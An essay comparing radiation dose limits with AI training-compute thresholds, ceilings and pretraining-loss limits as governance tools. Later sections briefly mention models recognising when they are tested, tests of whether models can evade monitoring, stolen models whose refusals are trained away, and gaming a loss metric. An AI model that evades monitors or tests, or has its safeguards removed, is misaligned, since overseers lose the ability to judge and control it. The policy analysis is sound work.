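# Exposure limits as a precedent for AI training-compute ceilings, and where the precedent fails

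## What exposure limits and training-compute ceilings are

An exposure limit is a legal maximum for how much of a harmful agent, such as radiation or a toxic chemical, a person may receive. Regulators have set such limits for decades without knowing exactly where harm begins. A training-compute ceiling, a much newer idea, is a maximum on the amount of calculation that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Its supporters fear that a large enough training run could produce a system beyond human control, and they admit that nobody knows how large that run would have to be. Exposure limits look like a precedent because regulators set them under similar uncertainty. Whether they are a good precedent depends on how each kind of limit works, and radiation is the natural place to begin because the people who set radiation limits have published their reasoning in detail.

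### Building a dose limit

Much of that reasoning comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists that dates from a 1928 congress of radiologists. ICRP cannot make law, so national regulators turn its advice into rules. Its current advice is *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007). The basic procedure is to choose a quantity to measure, relate it to harm, decide how much risk to tolerate or how much margin to leave, set a limit, enforce it, and revise it as knowledge improves.

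Physicists can measure how much energy radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue, but that figure alone is a poor guide to harm. Alpha particles do more damage than X-rays for the same energy, and some organs develop cancer more readily than others. ICRP therefore weights the energy by type of radiation and by organ, and adds up the results to get the effective dose. The unit is the sievert (Sv), but most doses at work or at home are so small that people use millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. Regulators can use effective dose to add radiation from a machine outside the body to radiation from dust inside the lungs.

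The next step is the dose-response curve, which relates the size of a dose to the probability or severity of harm. Radiation has two different ones. A high dose kills or disables enough cells to visibly injure a tissue, as when skin burns. Specialists call such injuries tissue reactions, or deterministic effects. They occur only above a threshold dose, because a critical number of cells must fail before the injury shows, and they get worse as the dose rises further. ICRP judges that no tissue loses function in any clinically relevant way at absorbed doses up to around 100 milligray, which for X-rays corresponds to about 100 mSv.

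Cancer, by contrast, is a stochastic effect, meaning that it occurs at random. A larger dose makes cancer more likely but not more severe. ICRP puts heritable disease in the same class. For stochastic effects it relies on the linear no-threshold model (LNT), the assumption that every dose adds risk in proportion to its size.

Regulators and advisory bodies that use the linear no-threshold (LNT) model acknowledge that it is a working assumption. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) calls it prudent and scientifically plausible, but thinks evidence is unlikely to confirm it unambiguously. The ICRP also notes that the French Academies dissented in a 2005 report, arguing for a practical threshold. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its present limits on LNT in 1991, and described the choice as a policy decision made in the absence of convincing evidence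 for a threshold.

Regulators can set a limit for tissue reactions fairly easily, by finding the threshold dose and putting the limit some way below it. That method fails for cancer. If every dose carries some risk, then, as ICRP concedes, no clear line separates "safe" from "dangerous". Epidemiology can estimate how much the risk rises with dose, but somebody has to decide how much risk people should accept. ICRP treats this as a value judgement, which different societies might make differently. In 1991 the NRC based its judgement on the ordinary dangers of other jobs. It chose a limit for workers at which their risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer roughly equalled the risk of death among workers in industries without radiation.

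Toxicologists often set a chemical's exposure limit by giving groups of animals different doses and finding the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which they see no harm. They then divide it by an uncertainty factor, often 100, to leave a margin for differences between animals and people and between one person and another. Suppose that rats show liver damage at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight each day and none at 5. The NOAEL is 5, and a factor of 100 gives a human limit of 0.05. Toxicologists can set this limit without knowing whether damage in rats begins at 10 or 40, but they must have tested some doses, including one that did harm.

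Bodies that accept the same science still choose different exposure limits. ICRP recommends 1 mSv a year for members of the public. For workers it recommends 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no single year above 50. *Application of the 2007 Recommendations of the ICRP to the UK* (Cooper, Bouffler and colleagues, 2009) advised British regulators to drop the averaging and hold workers to 20 mSv every year. The NRC considered ICRP's lower figure for workers but rejected it based on its own regulatory experience, so the American limit for workers is still 50 mSv a year. The limit for workers is deliberately higher than the limit for the public because workers usually gain something from the job that exposes them, whereas a family living near a reactor may gain little more than everybody else.

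ICRP also requires exposures below the limit to be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", taking economic and social factors into account. It calls this duty optimisation, though most practitioners know it as ALARA. Cooper and colleagues repeat ICRP's warning that "optimisation of protection is not minimisation of dose", since a large expense to avoid a trivial dose may do more harm than good. In 2026 the NRC proposed dropping ALARA from its rules while keeping the linear model, in response to complaints that American practice no longer observes this distinction.

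To enforce the limits for workers, an employer can give each one a badge that records radiation. Regulators can't do that for a whole town, so they estimate the dose to a "representative person", someone typical of the more heavily exposed residents. The limits cover the total dose from all regulated sources, but exclude natural background radiation and the doses that patients receive in treatment, where a fixed cap could stop a doctor from helping. The limits have also changed with the evidence and with opinion. ICRP issued full sets of recommendations in 1977, 1990 and 2007, and in 1990 it cut its recommended limit for workers from 50 mSv a year to the present 20.

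### The public limit in numbers

The limit of 1 mSv a year makes a convenient example, because LNT turns it into a risk by a single multiplication. Cooper and colleagues reproduce ICRP's coefficient for cancer in the whole population, which is 5.5 percent per sievert. One millisievert is 0.001 Sv, so:

0.001 Sv × 0.055 per Sv = 0.000055

That is 5.5 in 100,000, or about 1 in 18,000, for each year a person spends exactly at the limit. Any resulting cancer might appear decades later. Including heritable effects raises the coefficient to 5.7 percent, which barely changes the result. Seventy years at the limit would add up to a risk of about 0.4 percent.

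The 5.5 percent measures what ICRP calls detriment, rather than the number of cancers or deaths, and gives a fatal cancer more weight than a curable one. For deaths alone, ICRP uses a rounder figure of about 5 percent per sievert. The coefficient is an average over both sexes and all ages, so it does not give the risk to any particular person. It is based mainly on survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, many of whom received far more than 1 mSv all at once. To estimate the risk at small doses, ICRP divides the slope by 2, a factor it describes as a broad judgement.

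The same arithmetic shows how much the tolerated risk varies. The coefficient for adults is 4.1 percent per sievert, so a worker who receives 20 mSv takes on a risk of about 82 in 100,000 for that year, roughly fifteen times the figure for the public. Both risks are tiny compared with the ordinary risk of dying of a solid tumour, which is about 20 percent for Americans, according to figures that the NRC cites. No study could detect an extra 0.0055 percentage points against that background, so nobody has checked the calculated risk at the public limit by observation, and perhaps nobody ever will. ICRP accordingly warns against multiplying very small doses by very large populations to predict how many people will die, although the coefficient is good enough for choosing a limit.

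### Training compute

To train a model, a developer runs a huge amount of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, a little at a time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed.

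These numbers are easier to grasp as a count of chips running for a year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the A100, a widely used AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. One A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, or about 10^22 in a year. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore take a hundred of these chips a year, 10^25 would take a thousand, and 10^26 ten thousand. Real training needs more chips than this because it never reaches a chip's full rated speed, though newer chips reduce the number.

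Regulators chose compute because it tends to go along with abilities that might be dangerous, not because anyone thinks arithmetic itself is. Researchers have found regular relations, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well the model predicts text it has not seen. Better prediction tends to bring greater ability at practical tasks, some of which, such as breaking into computers, can hurt people. Heim and Koessler accept that these links are loose, calling compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm.

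The advantage of using compute is convenience. A developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data before training starts, so it can easily estimate the total compute before there is a model to test. Companies that rent out chips know how much their customers use, and can confirm a developer's figure without learning how the model works. Because compute costs money, a high enough threshold applies to firms that spend millions on a single run but not to universities and small companies. Better measures of danger exist in principle, such as tests of a model's abilities, but Heim and Koessler argue that these are much harder to carry out and come too late to serve as a first filter.

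### Thresholds and ceilings

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties, such as reporting or testing, but may then go ahead. A compute ceiling is an amount above which nobody may train. Lawmakers choose these limits, whereas the threshold dose for a tissue reaction, such as a skin burn, is a biological property of the tissue.

The compute figures now in law are thresholds. The best known is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, uses 10^26 FLOP, and the law is largely meant to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an arrangement in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies get the means to check their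 claims. The paper adds that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first compute threshold in 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on taking office. California's legislature passed an earlier bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it and asked for expert advice. In response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and urged lawmakers to provide a way to change the threshold's value and, if necessary, the quantity it measures.

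Training-compute ceilings are found only in proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop work towards AI far more capable than humans. The treaty's main limit is 10^24 FLOP, a deliberately cautious figure above which training would be prohibited. The paper calls this limit the "Strict Threshold", but the prohibition makes it a ceiling in the sense used here. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

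| Rule | Line | What happens above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developers must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft | Law since 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers must disclose safety practices and report serious incidents | Law since 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers had to notify the government and share the results of safety tests | Revoked in 2025 |
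| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may train | Proposal |

The proposed ceiling is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Both are below the European threshold for presuming systemic risk, but the treaty would make it illegal to train a new model on the same scale. People could still use existing ones.

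The gap reflects the different consequences of misplacing a threshold and a ceiling, not a disagreement about where danger starts. A misplaced threshold creates some unnecessary paperwork or leaves a few models unexamined until someone corrects it. A ceiling that is too low forbids useful work, and one that is too high fails to prevent the dangerous training it is meant to stop. Heim and Koessler defend compute as a trigger for scrutiny but argue against using it alone to decide which safeguards a developer must finally adopt. Their case for thresholds therefore gives only limited support for a ceiling.

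### The appeal of the comparison

ICRP recommended a public radiation limit of 1 mSv a year without knowing the dose at which the danger of cancer begins, and by its own account the evidence to settle that question will probably never come. This precedent appeals to supporters of compute ceilings because a common objection to any ceiling, that the number would be arbitrary when nobody can say where the danger lies, would also rule out the public limit on radiation.

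Scher and colleagues make a comparison with nuclear safety themselves. They argue that accepting even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is inconsistent with how societies treat other hazards, since nuclear regulators demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Like the NRC's comparison of radiation workers with other workers, this is an argument about how much risk to tolerate. It is persuasive if the 10 percent figure is anywhere near right. But that figure rests on expert opinion, without evidence comparable to the decades of medical records from Japan, and the argument does not establish what amount of compute would reduce the risk to a level a nuclear regulator would accept.

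Comparing compute limits with dose limits part by part goes further than Scher and colleagues do in that passage, so the comparison needs its own justification. It works rather well for the softer figures, called constraints and reference levels, that ICRP uses alongside its dose limits to guide planning. If a dose exceeds one of these figures, ICRP wants the reasons investigated but does not regard the excess by itself as grounds for regulatory action. The European and Californian thresholds play a similar role. They identify cases that deserve a closer look, and setting one at the wrong level does limited damage.

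A training-compute ceiling corresponds to the dose limit itself, but this comparison is harder to make. Multiplying the public dose limit by a risk coefficient gives a risk of 5.5 in 100,000, and anyone who finds that too high or too low can argue for a different limit. There is no such coefficient for training compute, so a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP can't be converted into a risk in the same way.

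## What is measured: a dose in the body and the compute used in training

ICRP designed its unit of radiation dose so that a single coefficient could convert a dose into a risk. The unit is based on the absorbed dose, which is the energy deposited per kilogram, measured in grays (1 Gy is one joule per kilogram). Radiation does its damage by breaking molecules inside cells, so five gray to the whole body can kill a person within weeks, even though the same energy as heat would warm the body by little more than a thousandth of a degree.

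To allow for the differences between kinds of radiation, ICRP multiplies the absorbed dose in each organ by a radiation weighting factor, which is 1 for X-rays and gamma rays, 2 for protons and 20 for alpha particles. It then multiplies the result by a tissue weighting factor, which reflects how much that organ contributes to the total harm when radiation reaches the whole body evenly. The lungs, stomach and colon each get 0.12, the thyroid and liver 0.04, and the skin 0.01. Adding up the organs gives the effective dose in sieverts:

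effective dose = sum of (tissue factor × radiation factor × absorbed dose)

The sum covers every organ and every type of radiation that reaches it, and the tissue factors for the whole body add up to 1.

Suppose one worker breathes in a dust that emits alpha particles, which deliver 1 mGy to the lungs and almost nothing elsewhere. The effective dose is 1 × 20 × 0.12, or 2.4 mSv. Another worker stands in an X-ray beam that delivers 2.4 mGy evenly to the whole body, which also gives an effective dose of 2.4 mSv. The worker in the beam has absorbed more than a hundred times as much energy in total, but ICRP's method assigns both workers the same risk.

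Equal doses mean only roughly equal risks. The factors are rounded averages over both sexes and all ages, and ICRP changes them as new evidence comes in. Its 2007 advice raised the factor for the breast from 0.05 to 0.12 and cut the one for the ovaries and testes from 0.20 to 0.08. Still, the factors come from evidence about harm, including laboratory experiments and studies of exposed people.

Training compute is closer to the energy in joules than to the dose in sieverts, because a FLOP has no comparable factors. Regulators count an operation the same whether the model is learning from a well-edited textbook or the thousandth copy of an advertisement, and whether the developer's method is new or obsolete.

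### From compute to harm

The sievert also has the advantage of measuring radiation in the body. The dose already reflects distance, shielding and the length of the exposure, so the main remaining uncertainty is how the body will respond. Regulators count training compute much earlier, in the data centre, and a long chain of events separates it from any injury.

As already described, compute is loosely linked to prediction, and prediction to capability. Heim and Koessler extend this chain from capability to harm. A more capable model can do more damage if people misuse it or if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. People are also likely to use it more widely and rely on it more heavily, so its failures would do more harm. Factors other than compute can change the outcome at each link.

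| Link | What can vary while training compute stays fixed |
|---|---|
| From compute to prediction | Quality of the data, size of the model relative to the data, training method |
| From prediction to capability | Amount and kind of post-training |
| From capability to performance in use | Tools such as web search, and how long the model may work on each problem |
| From performance to access | Whether the developer keeps the model private, sells a monitored service or publishes the parameters |
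| From access to harm | Safeguards, users' intentions and skill, and the defences of whatever they attack |

The last two rows matter even for a single model. A company might offer the model through a service that refuses to write malicious software and closes the accounts of people who keep asking. If somebody steals the parameters and trains away the refusals, the stolen copy has the same training compute as the original.

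The counterpart to this in radiation is the activity of a source, which physicists measure in becquerels, or atomic decays per second. A gram of radioactive caesium has the same activity in a lead safe as on a kitchen table, but the danger depends on where it is and who is near it.

### How loose the link is

The computer scientist Hooker (2024) criticizes compute as a measure of risk in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. The paper calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and predicts that the thresholds now in law will probably fail to reduce risk. Part of the evidence is a public leaderboard on which small models increasingly beat much larger ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, scored well below Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. Hooker attributes these results to better data and training methods.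 For instance, developers who remove duplicates and low-quality text can get the same performance from a smaller dataset, and so with fewer operations.

These comparisons count parameters, however, and a ceiling would count compute. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion:

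Llama-3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

The gap in compute is therefore about fivefold, much less than the more than twentyfold gap in size. Hooker's point still holds after this correction, because the model trained with less compute was the better one. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, with its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, would have prohibited Falcon's training and allowed Llama's with approval and monitoring.

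Hooker also objects that no government has justified its threshold. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, already grow with scale far below 10^25 FLOP. Hooker argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which new and more dangerous abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place.

Later work has weakened this last claim somewhat. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that, with the ratio of data to model size held fixed, a simple formula can predict scores on several popular tests from the training budget. A developer that sticks to one recipe may therefore be able to forecast its next model quite well, but a regulator needs a number that holds across companies with different recipes. Forecasting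 a test score is also easier than forecasting an ability that no test yet measures.

Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts each year to cover a set percentage of new models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. An adjustable number could work for a threshold, which is only used to identify the most advanced models, but a ceiling that adjusted the same way would rise along with the models it was supposed to prevent.

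Much of Hooker's evidence concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since shifted a good deal of effort to other stages. According to a 2025 article by Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, and writers from Google DeepMind, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of all training compute when European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, and more pretraining reliably meant a better model. The article gives three reasons why this no longer holds.

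Some kinds of training give much more capability per operation than others. In reasoning training, developers reward a model for solving problems, and it learns to work through many intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on top of it. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on hard competition mathematics. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that the scores would hardly have changed if OpenAI had used the same amount of compute for more pretraining.

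Part of that gain came from inference compute (the computation a model uses when it runs), because the version of o1 in the comparison also uses more computation on each answer. A ceiling on training compute would not count this computation, so the owner of a finished model could keep buying it indefinitely.

Developers also use compute that the usual count leaves out. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance while using about 3 percent of the compute. Regulators typically count only the student's training, though the teacher's training had the most influence on what the student could learn. Counting both would be more accurate, but then every small model derived from a very large training run would exceed the threshold. Similar problems arise when one model generates the training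 text for another, or when a developer trains a separate model to grade answers. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate such text, but President Biden's executive order did not.

A model's abilities also depend on the tools people connect it to. The same model does much better at programming when it can run code, read files and search the web, and none of this adds to its training compute. Epoch AI concludes that periodically updating the threshold would probably not be enough. That would work if developers were only getting steadily more efficient at pretraining, but nobody understands well how the newer uses of compute contribute to capability or how they interact. There is no equivalent yet of the weighting factors used to calculate radiation dose, and the number of things that would need weighting keeps growing.

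### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler had already conceded much of this when they called compute a crude proxy. They reply that Hooker misunderstands the purpose of a threshold, which is to serve as a first filter. It will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but they consider both errors acceptable if a better assessment follows. A developer that crosses the threshold must test its model, and the results determine which safeguards it needs. The regulator can remove precautions that prove unnecessary. Separate rules can cover dangerous models below the threshold, such as specialised ones for biology.

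Heim and Koessler defend thresholds well, but their argument about what to count is weaker. They recommended counting only pretraining, because the known scaling laws describe pretraining and because later stages usually used only about 1 percent as much compute, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of. But they also accepted estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in compute. A year later, Epoch AI reported that developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months, and that reasoning training could soon make up most of the total training compute. If it does, a count limited to pretraining would leave out most of the compute as well as much of the capability.

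Even so, Epoch AI still sees a use for compute, because it is easy to estimate and check, and because the most capable models will probably still come from the companies that spend the most. More recent evidence casts some doubt on the second reason. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, relays a disclosure by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that most of the models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable anywhere, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is below the Californian threshold but well within reach of the European one, so a compute filter can still catch such models if lawmakers set it low enough.

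None of this does much to support a ceiling. A threshold can use a crude measure because a closer look follows. But a developer that has to stop at a ceiling never produces the model that a regulator would test, so the ceiling has to rely on the crude measure alone.

### A limit on pretraining loss

One improvement would be to measure something further along the chain. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

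Suppose the next word in a document is "mat", and the model gave it a probability of 0.5. The loss for that word is the negative logarithm of the probability, −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. If the model had given it a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11. Pretraining loss is the average of these values over a large body of text, and lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same result as a number of equally likely words to choose from, so a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.

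Loss has an advantage over compute as the basis for a limit. If a developer finds better data or a better pretraining method, its model's loss falls even when compute stays the same, so loss already includes some of the weighting that a FLOP count lacks. Pachocki thinks it captures the most important part. On this view, developers' other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

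The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the few sentences that describe the limit itself. Pachocki suggests "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would commit not to cross until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In effect this is a voluntary, temporary ceiling measured by loss instead of compute. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but admits not knowing what they will be.

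OpenAI published its own figures with the proposal. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the testing organisation METR, explains that for these figures OpenAI measured 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same unseen sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

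A loss of 0.70 at OpenAI is not equivalent to a loss of 0.70 at another company, because developers divide text into tokens differently and average the loss over tokens. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, but one divides it into 400 tokens and the other into 500. The average loss per token will be 20 percent lower for the model with 500. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. People at OpenAI replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and they seem to be right, since one can average over characters instead and give every company the same text. Of all the objections to loss, this one most resembles a problem that ICRP solved when it put different exposures on a common scale.

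A harder problem is that pretraining loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's figures on the company's behalf and published a similar curve for Claude. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's index of general capability, and the figures are in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

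| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The index is Anthropic's version of one that Epoch AI maintains, which combines many tests into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test by finding the values that best fit all the scores at once. A point on the scale has no meaning by itself, and a score of 142.5 is not "12 percent better" than 127. The best score on Epoch AI's public index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without such training. The gap of 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 is therefore very roughly a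 year of progress at the faster rate. The comparison is imprecise because Anthropic has added many tests of its own, and *Epoch AI*, a page of independent notes on the organisation, warns against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, their pretraining losses should be similar because both began as the same pretrained model. Comparing them still shows how much pretraining loss leaves out. GPT-4.5 and o3 make a stronger case against the limit because GPT-4.5 has the lower loss, but o3 scores 12 points higher. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

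Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper one, which a ceiling needs. A radiation limit protects people because a dose below 1 mSv keeps the estimated risk below a known figure, but a regulator who kept a model's loss above a limit would still not know how capable the model might become.

However, these figures come from a period that suits Kaplan's argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and infers that nearly all of its progress over that time came from post-training. Loss was therefore bound to look uninformative about capability. It has been falling quickly since early 2026, and comparisons among the newest models might show a closer connection. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby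 Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that the sample of text was small.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an independent assessment, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. In it, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version of the proposal, in which developers agree not to train models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They judged that it would do good, but less than other ways of slowing AI down. They think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI that surpasses human AI researchers, and that this AI could then build even smarter ones despite the limit. Developers would also keep discovering better methods in the meantime, and could progress very fast if the limit were ever lifted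 or broken.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about cheating. They give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any word containing that letter, and the logarithm of zero makes its loss infinite. Auditors would catch a trick this obvious but might miss a subtler one, and some honest changes to training might also raise the loss. Lowering a recorded radiation dose in a similar way would require tampering with the badge.

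Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as it stands, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They regard the omission of post-training as a reason to add further limits. That seems fair for a first step that companies might take together. Whether the limit could work by itself depends on how far post-training can go without better pretraining, and they say they are unsure about that. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage developers to put more effort into post-training.

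### Limits on capability itself

Limiting dangerous capabilities directly would target the danger more closely than limiting compute or loss, but capabilities can't be measured until late in development. A developer can calculate a run's compute in advance and check the loss during the run, stopping if it gets too low. Testing whether a model can plan a cyberattack means giving it the task, which requires a model that has already been through most of its post-training. Heim and Koessler rejected such tests as a first filter because of this delay.

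The delay hardly matters for a threshold, because the tests can still come before release, but it may defeat the purpose of a ceiling. If the fear is that a sufficiently capable system would escape human control, a test would detect such a system too late, and even a model that is never released can leak or be stolen. Toxicologists are better placed, since they can give a dangerous dose to a few rats without exposing anyone else.

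Developers can reduce the delay by pausing at intervals to test an unfinished model, or by using results from small models to forecast large ones. However, a test of an unfinished model does not show what later training and better tools will add. A failed test is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them, which would make the results harder to trust.

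Kaplan's own alternative still involves the delay. It keeps pretraining loss as one measure among several. According to Faisal, it adds an index of capability after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the numbers. This would give a much fuller picture than a count of operations. But it would mostly control what a company does with a model it has already trained, so it is a different kind of rule more than a substitute for a ceiling.

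### Proxies in exposure law

So far this section has compared compute with the sievert, the best measure in exposure law. Regulators often limit something much further from the body. The NRC, for example, limits the concentration of radioactive substances in workplace air. For each substance, it calculates how much a worker could inhale in a year before reaching the dose limit, then divides by 2,400 cubic metres, the volume a person breathes in 2,000 hours of light work. The resulting concentration is only a proxy for dose, since a worker who breathes harder or stays longer will receive a larger dose from the same air. Limits on factory emissions are even less direct, because wind, chimney height and the distance to the nearest houses can all change what people breathe while the emissions stay the same.

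Nuclear regulators also use the activity of a source, the quantity that most resembles training compute. The NRC lets people possess small amounts of radioactive material without a licence, and sets the amount separately for each substance. It allows 1,000 microcuries of tritium, a weakly radioactive form of hydrogen, but only 0.1 microcuries of polonium-210, which is extremely poisonous if swallowed. Like a compute threshold, each limit applies at the source and triggers a duty when exceeded. The ten-thousandfold difference between the two amounts serves the same purpose as weighting factors, which compute lacks.

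Some exposure limits also lack such factors. European and American law limits fine particles in outdoor air by total mass, so a microgram of ammonium sulphate counts the same as a microgram of diesel soot. Toxicologists suspect that some particles are considerably more harmful than others, but regulators have set limits without waiting for the question to be settled. A defender of compute ceilings can reasonably argue that the law already uses unweighted proxies, and that the difference between particles and FLOP is partly one of degree.

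The mass of particles in the air is an acceptable measure because epidemiologists have compared it with death rates in hundreds of cities and found that people die sooner where it is higher, even though they don't know exactly which particles cause the harm. The NRC likewise derives its limits for air from a dose whose risk ICRP has estimated. Regulators currently don't know how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe or how much compute produces that capability, and they would need both figures to derive a compute ceiling in the same way.

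## The missing dose-response curve

Epidemiologists draw a dose-response curve for radiation by finding a large group of people with recorded doses, waiting several decades, and counting how many die of cancer at each dose. Nuclear workers suit this method unusually well because they have worn radiation badges since the 1940s.

### Cancer among nuclear workers

One of the most informative modern studies is INWORKS, which pools the records of nuclear workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) reports its latest results, which cover 309,932 people who had spent at least a year in the industry. The researchers followed the average worker for about 35 years. By the end of that period, 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers, which exclude leukaemia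 and other blood cancers. The average worker had accumulated 17.7 milligray (mGy), though some had more than 400. For the radiation in this study, 1 mGy is about 1 mSv.

The researchers compared workers of the same country, sex, age, birth decade, social class and length of employment, so that they differed as little as possible in anything except dose. They ignored the most recent ten years of each worker's exposure, since a tumour takes time to develop and kill. Then they fitted a straight line:

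death rate from solid cancer = baseline rate × (1 + 0.52 × dose in gray)

The excess relative rate of death from solid cancer is 0.52 per gray (90 percent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.77). Workers who had accumulated 100 mGy, or 0.1 gray, would therefore die of solid cancer at a rate about 5 percent above the baseline.

At the average dose, the increase is only about 1 percent. Radiation would then account for very roughly 300 of the 28,089 deaths, and nobody can say which 300. An effect this small could easily come from something else, such as smoking, and INWORKS has no records of who smoked. Richardson and colleagues checked indirectly by leaving out lung cancer, and the estimate fell only to 0.46. They also found little relation between dose and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes and low-dose radiation is not known to cause.

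The INWORKS estimate was 1.22 per gray for workers hired in 1958 or later but only 0.20 for those hired earlier. Badges improved over the years, so the later figure is probably more reliable, but a sixfold difference within one study shows that the slope is far from settled. The Life Span Study of Japanese atomic-bomb survivors, on which ICRP mainly relies, gives 0.32 per sievert for men exposed at working ages, which is lower than the overall INWORKS figure but statistically compatible with it. ICRP halves the survivors' slope for small doses, partly because it expects slow exposure to do less damage than a single burst, but INWORKS found no sign of this.

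### The dispute over low doses

Most people who worry about radiation limits care about doses far below 100 mGy, so Richardson and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the lower part of the dose range.

| Cumulative doses included | Excess relative rate per gray | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.77 |
| 0–400 mGy | 0.63 | 0.34 to 0.92 |
| 0–200 mGy | 0.97 | 0.55 to 1.39 |
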